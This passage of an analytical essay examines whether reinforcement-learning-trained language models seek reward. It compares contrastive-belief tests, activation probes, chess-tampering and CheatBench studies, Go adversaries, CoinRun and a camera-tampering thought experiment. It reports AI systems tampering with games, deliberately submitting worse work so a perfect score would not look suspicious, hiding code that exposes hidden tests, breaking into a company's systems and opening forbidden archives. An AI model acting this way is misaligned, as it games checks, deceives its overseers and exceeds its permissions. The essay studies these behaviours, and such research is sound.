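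The other possibility is that the test didn't work on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before getting reliable results. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up is poor. Even in their own experiments, models that could answer direct questions about the planted beliefs often failed to recall them in more complicated tasks.

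A positive control would help separate these explanations. Golechha and colleagues have trained Olmo 3 models that cheat on coding tasks. If the contrastive test found a larger grader gap in those models than in ordinary Olmo, the null result would be much stronger evidence. If it found no gap in a model that openly reasons about satisfying its grader, the test would more likely be at fault.

Meinke writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, which seems too strong given these results. The o3 trend comes from a single training run, and the released o3 went through safety training, which these checkpoints did not. The original Kimi K2.5 had an average grader gap of only 2 points on comprehensions. However, gpt-oss-120b is a released model and clearly favored the grader before anyone trained it to cheat, so the effect isn't confined to unfinished checkpoints. Most of the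 tasks were short programming problems, and none of these results shows how a model behaves during work that takes days.

### What models write about graders

Many models reason about graders without special prompting, which is a different kind of evidence. Højmark and colleagues report that Schoen and Nitishinskaya found more metagaming (reasoning about oversight outside the scenario) in o3 as its capabilities training went on. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early training snapshots that guessed what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to match. Claude Mythos Preview once obtained the correct answers without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

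These remarks don't always match what a model does. A model can think about its grader and then ignore it or act against it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that written reasoning often has no clear connection to the final action. On tasks that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but 39–42% of transcripts ended in an action aimed at the grader. So the checkpoints took at least some of those actions without writing about graders.

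Those ranges also show that the two checkpoints barely differed on either measure, although the contrastive test found a large difference between them. The tasks differed, so this isn't a direct comparison of methods. But counting remarks or suspicious actions on these tasks would have given little sign of any change during training.

Some of a model's actions are evidence about its goals even without written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In its trial submissions, the model hid code that would expose information about the hidden tests. This code clearly targeted the evaluation, though the model's goal might have been to please the grader or just to finish the task.

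### What activations add

Anthropic has also looked for awareness of graders in its models' activations. For Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, quoted in a comment on the summary by Højmark and colleagues, describes how Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into ordinary language and checked the results with linear probes. Unwritten awareness of graders was common in some coding environments, especially those where the grader was easy to exploit. Most of it seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work, but in some cases the model appeared to act deliberately to satisfy the grader it imagined.

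Anthropic then tested whether this awareness affects behaviour. The researchers compared activations on contrasting prompts to find directions that represent awareness of a grader, then steered the model away from those directions while it worked. The steered model earned less reward and showed less of three behaviours that the researchers believed its graders encouraged. This is stronger evidence of an effect on behaviour than a probe alone, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

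The effects were mostly superficial, however. Steering reduced some habits of style and presentation, not all of them obviously desirable, and produced no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. When Anthropic made training environments look more like ordinary use, some of the coding habits changed considerably, but awareness of the grader fell only a little. Much of the difference between the model's behaviour in training and in ordinary use therefore seems to have causes other than awareness of the grader.

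Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, point out that Anthropic's findings concern awareness of graders and do not measure reward-seeking directly. Steering weakens the model's awareness that a grader exists. The contrastive test leaves the grader in place and changes what the model believes the grader rewards, which is closer to the definition of reward-seeking. But the test requires finetuning the model, while steering works on the original weights. Nobody has published both measurements for the same model. Doing so would show whether checkpoints with more internal awareness of graders also have larger grader gaps.

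### Turner's reply

By December 2025, reward hacking had become common enough that people were asking Turner whether reward was the optimisation target after all. He replied that the term "reward hacking" covers two different things. In nearly every observed case, a model finds an unintended solution to its task, such as code that contains the expected answers. His 2022 argument concerned systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake. As evidence that models rarely do this, he cited an Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model by stages towards changing its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

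Turner didn't think that remarks about reward showed whether a model was seeking it either. A model that writes about earning more reward might want the reward, or might use the word loosely to mean doing the task well. But he withdrew his old argument that thoughts about reward would come too late in training to become a central motive. In 2022 he had not appreciated that language models already understand reward when reinforcement learning starts. He now considered reward optimisation more likely, though he still predicted that it would not arise spontaneously.

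His point about remarks mostly doesn't apply to the contrastive test, which changes a belief and measures what the model then does instead of relying on remarks. The models Redwood Research trained also weaken the case for separating reward hacking from an interest in reward. At least in gpt-oss-120b, as the model learned to cheat on tests, it also became much more likely to write code in whatever style the grader favored.

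A more modest explanation is that models like o3 badly want to solve the task, meaning roughly whatever makes the tests pass. That could explain many cheats and may explain Meinke's main example, in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He attributes the break-in to a general pursuit of high reward, because training had surely never rewarded that particular act. But a model that wanted above all to finish its task might have done the same. This explanation fits the broken promises less well. A model that cared only about finishing would have used the forbidden tool whether or not the grader rewarded honesty, but the late checkpoint almost stopped using it when it believed that the grader did.

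None of these experiments shows that a model seeks reward for its own sake. The contrastive test never separates reward from the grader's approval, and a model that satisfied graders only to avoid modification would show the same gap. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* identifies this instrumental reward-seeking as the strongest reason to expect reward-seeking models to be harder to correct through training. So these results don't refute Turner's claim about final aims, even though the late o3 checkpoints count as reward-seeking under the broader definition used here.

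### Why a Go engine cannot take the test

In the contrastive test, researchers change a model's belief about its grader without changing the grader. They can't run it on AlphaGo Zero because AlphaGo Zero has no such belief, and reversing the scoring rules in its search or training games would change the grader itself.

The test also requires a second authority whose wishes conflict with the grader's, but a Go network has no concept of a developer or spectator who might want something else. Meinke similarly says that a well-known boat-racing program, which learned to spin in circles and collect points instead of finishing the race, had no concept of what was rewarding it.

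Olmo 3's result and a Go engine's lack of reward-seeking are different kinds of evidence. Olmo could have followed what it believed its grader preferred, but as far as vigji could measure, reinforcement learning did not make it do so. The gap between copies with different beliefs about the grader is undefined for a Go engine, because no two copies of it could differ only in those beliefs.

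## Cases that separate the differences

o3 and AlphaGo Zero differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters for reward-seeking. o3 learned about graders from text, trained on many kinds of task, and often works on a computer where it can reach more than the task itself. AlphaGo Zero had one game, one grader and no text. Other systems have some of these features and lack the rest. Language models playing chess are a good place to start, because they face nearly the same task as a chess engine.

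### Language models at the chessboard

In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, asked language models to win a game against the chess engine Stockfish. The models played Black and entered their moves through a shell, a text interface for running commands on a computer (Fortune, 2025). AlphaZero can only choose a legal move, but these models could also read and change files.

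They had almost no chance of winning by playing well. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated o3 at 758 Elo on its low reasoning setting. The Elo formula predicts that a player with that rating would score about 2.5 points in a million games against an opponent rated 3,000, well below Stockfish's rating.

o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won normally. o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, takes these figures from the study's third version, which replaced the ones in early press reports. In some runs the model got its moves from a chess engine, and in others it changed the game's files. The judges who classified the runs disagreed on up to a quarter of them.

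Models trained to reason at length tampered more readily. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tampered only after the researchers changed the prompt to emphasize the opponent's strength. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered with the ordinary prompt, even with its reasoning mode switched off, so the tendency didn't depend on that mode. Reinforcement learning may be the cause, but these models differ in many other ways. The released o1 and o3-mini made no attempts, though they had more technical failures and may not have got far enough to try tampering.

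A reward-seeker would tamper if it believed that its grader checked only the result. A model that took the word "win" literally would also tamper, but without thinking about a grader. o1-preview's reasoning fits the literal explanation better because it is about the instruction rather than who will score the result. In a losing position, it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025).

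Critics of the study argued that the models may not have been cheating at all. The researchers had told them to win against a powerful engine, invited them to look around, and given them the use of a whole computer. Someone locked in a room who had to beat a chess engine to get out could reasonably edit the game file. Defenders replied that the models knew the well-known rules of chess, and that most models left the files alone under the same prompt. According to The Decoder, the researchers believed that the word "powerful" in the prompt was enough to set off o1-preview's tampering.

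In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wording directly. They repeated Goodhart Labs' later version of the experiment, in which the agent can send requests to a chess engine during the game. The original prompt describes the test as measuring the agent's ability to beat the best chess programs, which no agent can do through its own play. The researchers changed that one sentence to describe the test as measuring chess ability "with other players". GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 18 of 20 games under the original prompt and in 3 of 20 under the new one. Claude Fable 5.1 used it in 6 of 20 under the original and in none under the new one. If the change had no effect on Fable, the chance that all six of those games would fall under the original prompt would be about 1%.

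This counts against a simple drive to win, because the engine was just as useful under either prompt. It doesn't separate the other explanations. A model that follows the user's wishes would see from the new prompt that the user wants it to choose its own moves, while a reward-seeker might infer that a grader measuring chess ability would penalize engine use. The sentence changes both what the user seems to want and what the grader seems to reward, a problem the contrastive test avoids.

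Explicit instructions are more informative because they leave less doubt about what the user wants. Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the prompts of their own chess task, where the agent starts from a favourable position and an honest win looks possible. Astra and Fable then never cheated, but Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 20% of games and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 87%. Gemini's behaviour is hard to blame on an unclear request, but it could still come from a habit of using whatever tool gives the best move, with no thought about scoring.

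A model that cheated only to satisfy its grader should also cheat less when it suspects that its honesty is being tested. Across the benchmark, agents cheated in 74.6% of episodes in which they voiced this suspicion and in 62.3% of the others. This is weak evidence against reward-seeking. The comparison mixes models and tasks, and an agent that has found a planted opportunity to cheat has both more chance to cheat and more reason to suspect a test.

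A model's behavior at chess is also a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but cheated in every episode of five other categories. Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games and in every episode that involved preparing documents for a client. The software that connects a model to its tools also makes a difference. Muse Spark cheated in 50% of board games with its developer's software and in 94% with a general-purpose version.

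### Exploiting a score without knowing about it

The chess study gave a language model access to a computer it could tamper with. Older game agents were not language models and had no such access, but some of them still exploited their scoring.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the boat-racing agent that Meinke mentions. Most people would say the aim of the game, CoastRunners, is to finish the race, but players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

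The agent hacked its reward with one grader, no text, and no way to affect the scoring, so reward hacking can occur without pretraining or a variety of tasks. But the agent's behaviour shows no sign of reward-seeking. If the designers had started to award points for finishing, it would presumably have kept circling until further training updates changed its habits.

As a remedy, OpenAI considered training on many similar games and inferring a "common sense" reward from them. It also recognized that an agent that had played many racing games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road never matters much. Such an agent would be mistaken about what a new grader rewards. The original boat agent could not make this mistake because it inferred nothing about graders.

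The adversaries that beat KataGo share the boat agent's features and also plan. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained them from random weights with a method like AlphaZero's. Each adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it planned against a model of this particular opponent.

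The first adversary won by exploiting Tromp-Taylor scoring, which counts every stone left on the board as alive. When people finish a game of Go, they agree which stones are doomed and remove them before counting. The adversary secured one corner and left stones scattered across KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, as a human player so far ahead might, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. The scattered stones stopped KataGo's area from counting, so the adversary won. It beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

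In AlphaGo Zero's tournament games, the difference between human and computer scoring did little harm. Here an agent trained against a single opponent found that difference and built its whole strategy on it. It didn't need a concept of scoring to do so, because the trick consists entirely of legal moves. (It also lost to human amateurs.)

When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the same training produced a second adversary, which captures large ring-shaped groups of stones. It beat KataGo in 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. KataGo is far stronger than any human with that much search, but the search relied on a network that misjudged these groups.

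In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to correct this with more varied training. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. With enough search, KataGo learned to win nearly every game against the attacks it had seen. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, then beat it in 81% of games with another ring. Human players find all of these rings easy to handle.

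Diverse training can favour a general strategy only if the network can represent that strategy. Nine rounds of training against different attacks should have favoured one general idea about rings, but KataGo seems to have learned a set of narrow defences instead. A pretrained language model already has the general idea of a grader, so representation is much less of an obstacle to reward-seeking in a language model than it would be in a game network.

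### Learning a goal that isn't the reward

The boat agent and the adversaries aimed at things that scored well, but the agent that ran right instead of seeking a coin learned the wrong goal even though its reward function had no flaw to exploit. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it from screen images in the game CoinRun, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 different levels. With the coin in new places, the agent got it 59% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a program that chose among three ways of moving right.

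Langosco and colleagues also found that the policy and its value estimate had learned different goals. The estimate was highest at the wall where the coin used to be, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the agent had followed the estimate, it would have stopped there, but it ran through in all 114 cases, so the policy had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. A search guided by the estimate would presumably have stopped at the wall instead of seeking the coin or the reward.

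Training on more levels did not help, because the coin was at the right-hand end in all of them. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. In a similar experiment, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then sought coins anywhere in a level. Variation in the feature that determined the reward, here the coin's position, made the difference. The corrected agent still learned to seek coins, not reward from the grader, because the grader rewarded the coin in every level and nothing in training favoured an interest in the grader itself.

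Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which goals an agent will learn. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents learned one goal, such as a red cross, and others learned a second goal afterwards. The researchers then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first.

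The choices were surprisingly consistent. A model that gives each object a score, and bases the odds of choosing one object over another only on the difference between their scores, correctly predicts the more popular object in about 90% of pairs not used to calculate the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from the first stage also persisted through the second.

Their explanation treats an object's value as the sum of weights on its features, and assumes that training on a goal adjusts those weights until the goal's value reaches a fixed target. In the simplest version, all features are equally easy to learn. Suppose the target is 4 and every weight starts at zero:

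| Training so far | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

After the first stage, a red ring is already worth 2 because it is red. The second stage only has to add 2 more, split between "red" and "ring". The agent therefore values rings less than it would have without the first stage, and it still values crosses although they no longer earn any reward. It prefers a blue cross to a blue ring by odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1.

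If language models learn in a similar way, an early wish to help could persist through later training and make a new motive less likely to form, but an early interest in graders could persist too. However, Brown and Young used small networks that see only mazes, and a version of their method that ignored the order of training did nearly as well. The more basic point that agents become attached to perceptible features that go along with reward applies best to language models. For a maze agent, these features are colours and shapes, but for a language model they can also include signs of a grader.

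### Agents that can see the rules or the reward

The agents above had one fixed scoring rule for every episode, so information about the scoring would not have helped them. KataGo is a partial exception among Go engines. Its developer trained it under several sets of rules, and its network receives the current rules as part of its input. Two copies given different rules can therefore play differently in the same position, which is closer to the contrastive test than anything possible with AlphaGo Zero. But this input is the only information about the scoring that can change KataGo's play.

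Other agents have to work out what earns reward. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI and Berkeley introduced RL², a method that trains a recurrent network on many tasks and gives it its own past actions and rewards as input. Gwern's network with two levers is a simple case. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, the good lever changes at random between trials, and each trial has ten pulls. A network that always pulls the same lever averages 5 per trial. One that switches after a failure averages 9.5, with 0.5 from the first pull and 9 from the rest. Training therefore strongly favours networks that use the reward they observe to choose the next pull.

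DeepMind's AdA (2023), an agent with a long memory, applied the same idea on a much larger scale, training on a vast range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Its inputs include its previous reward and a description of its goal, but not always the rules for combining objects. Over several attempts at an unfamiliar task, it tries things out, remembers what worked and improves without any change to its weights.

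RL² and AdA show that an agent can learn to use information about reward without pretraining on text, provided that the tasks vary and the input shows what each one rewards. But these agents learn which actions are rewarded, and they may not represent anything that determines the reward. In the lever game, the network only has to store that the left lever gives reward.

A test could go further with AdA, because it has both a stated goal and a reward signal. Researchers could show it false rewards for actions that work against the stated goal. If AdA followed the rewards, it would at least be putting the reward signal ahead of the stated goal, much as the o3 checkpoint followed the scoring hint over the instruction. AdA would still lack o3's ability to reason about who was scoring it and why.

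Language-model agents often get this kind of feedback too. In several CheatBench tasks, the agent can submit an answer to a checker, see whether it is correct, and try again. Unlike an RL² network, a language model can interpret that feedback as the output of a program someone wrote, and then look for the program.

### Language models with one strict grader

If pretraining were enough to produce reward-seeking, language models trained with a single reliable grader should also develop it. A language model trained by reinforcement learning only on chess would be a good test. It would have learned about graders in pretraining, but reasoning about them would not help it choose moves. By the selection argument, its reward-seeking should therefore not grow unless it could also tamper with the game during training.

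Much of the work on chess and language models is about whether the models understand the game. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) argues that strong results on chess benchmarks can come from matching patterns. Its small model KinGPT, which can only do chess puzzles, beat recent chess-trained language models on a large sample of beginner puzzles. This is a reason not to treat such language models as chess engines with language added, but it doesn't show what they aim at.

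*SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play on simple games such as a three-card version of poker, and the models also improved at mathematics. So training on a game with fixed rules can strengthen reasoning habits that are useful in other tasks. The measured change was in ordinary reasoning. Measuring the grader gap before and after such training would show whether the models' interest in the grader also changed.

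AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, comes closest to combining game-playing and language-model reinforcement learning. It joins a pretrained language model to a search like AlphaZero's. The model generates steps in the formal language Lean, the search explores combinations of steps, and Lean checks them. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

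AlphaProof's network learned from text, but its search covers only proof steps, much as a Go engine's search covers only moves. Lean, which checks the proofs, also applies the same rules to every proof. AlphaProof would therefore gain little from reasoning about its grader, and its search has no obvious place for such reasoning.

A strict checker doesn't rule out reward hacking, because someone still has to translate the problem into Lean. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If the translator overlooks this, the Lean statement may be much easier to prove than the intended problem. AlphaProof could then earn its reward with a valid proof that doesn't solve the intended problem. Like the boat, it would have exploited a mistake in the scoring without needing to know about it.

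Agents doing mathematics behave very differently from AlphaProof when they have files to explore. Phan and colleagues asked nine agents to prove open conjectures in workspaces with a path to an archive that supposedly contained a proof. The prompts implied that the agents should do their own work, but the agents entered the archive in 52% to 98% of episodes. Access to files can't explain the whole difference, because these agents were also trained differently from AlphaProof, but a search limited to proof steps could not have opened the archive.

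### A planner in the open world

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that reward-seeking does not require a language model. They describe a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number the camera sees. The agent can test which hypothesis is right by holding a piece of paper with a high number on it in front of the camera.

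A planner may find this experiment worthwhile even if it thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 a day for 1,000 days, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%. If that hypothesis is right, the paper earns 1 a day, a gain of 300 over the whole period. If it is wrong, the agent loses at most one day's reward. The expected gain is at least

0.01 × 300 − 0.99 × 0.7 ≈ 2.3.

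Over 100 days, the same test could lose about 0.4 on average, so an agent that plans further ahead has more reason to try it. After a successful test, the agent would also have a reason to stop anyone from taking the paper away, so Cohen, Hutter and Osborne regard this outcome as dangerous.

The argument requires an agent that forms hypotheses about the whole world, plans how to learn which are true, has no strong bias against the camera hypothesis, and can affect what the camera sees, but the agent need not use text. The CoinRun agent did none of this. It learned to run right and kept doing so when that no longer led to reward. AlphaGo Zero and the adversaries plan well, but only over board positions, and no legal move changes how their training computes reward.

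A planner might not hold up the paper even if it could. Byrnes notes in *Reward Function Design* that planners of the kind he studies generally judge plans with a learned value estimate, not with the reward itself. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, although their brains would reward them for taking them. Some alcoholics even take medication that makes drinking unpleasant, which Byrnes compares to editing their own reward function to match what they value. A planner could similarly reject the paper if its value estimate favoured a world that was actually going well.

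Byrnes doesn't find this very reassuring. Training usually corrects a value estimate after the AI carries out a bad plan, but if the plan was to edit the reward function or escape, the correction comes too late. He also expects continued training to make the estimate fit the reward too closely, including its errors. An AI whose reward depended on human feedback might then force people to give positive feedback. A penalty for lying has a similar flaw, because it looks the same during training as a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes argues that this last problem would also apply to future language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

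The open-world argument gives good reason to think that text pretraining isn't necessary for reward-seeking in principle. The KataGo adversaries are some support for this, since a planner with no text training found a weakness in the scoring that it could exploit through its moves. The CoinRun value estimate is a reason for doubt, since it came to assign high value to a wall. But none of the game-playing planners could reach its own grader, so they don't test the argument's main prediction. A language model can also arrive at reward-seeking more easily, because it can learn from text that something scores its work instead of having to discover this by experiment.

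| System | Text pretraining | Scoring during training | Tree search | Could act outside the game or proof | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Fixed | Yes | No | Plays to win under the rules it trained on |
| KataGo | No | Varied, with the rules in its input | Yes | No | Adapts to the stated rules but misjudges rings |
| KataGo's adversaries | No | Fixed | Yes | No | Exploit the scoring rules or KataGo's errors |
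| Boat-race agent | No | Fixed | No | No | Circles for points |
| CoinRun agent | No | Fixed | No | No | Runs right, past the coin |
| RL² networks and AdA | No | Varied, with past rewards in their input | No | No | Learn within a task which actions pay |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Fixed | Yes | No | Proves the formal statement it receives |
| o3 playing chess | Yes | Varied and often hidden | No | Yes | Tampers with the game in 88% of runs |
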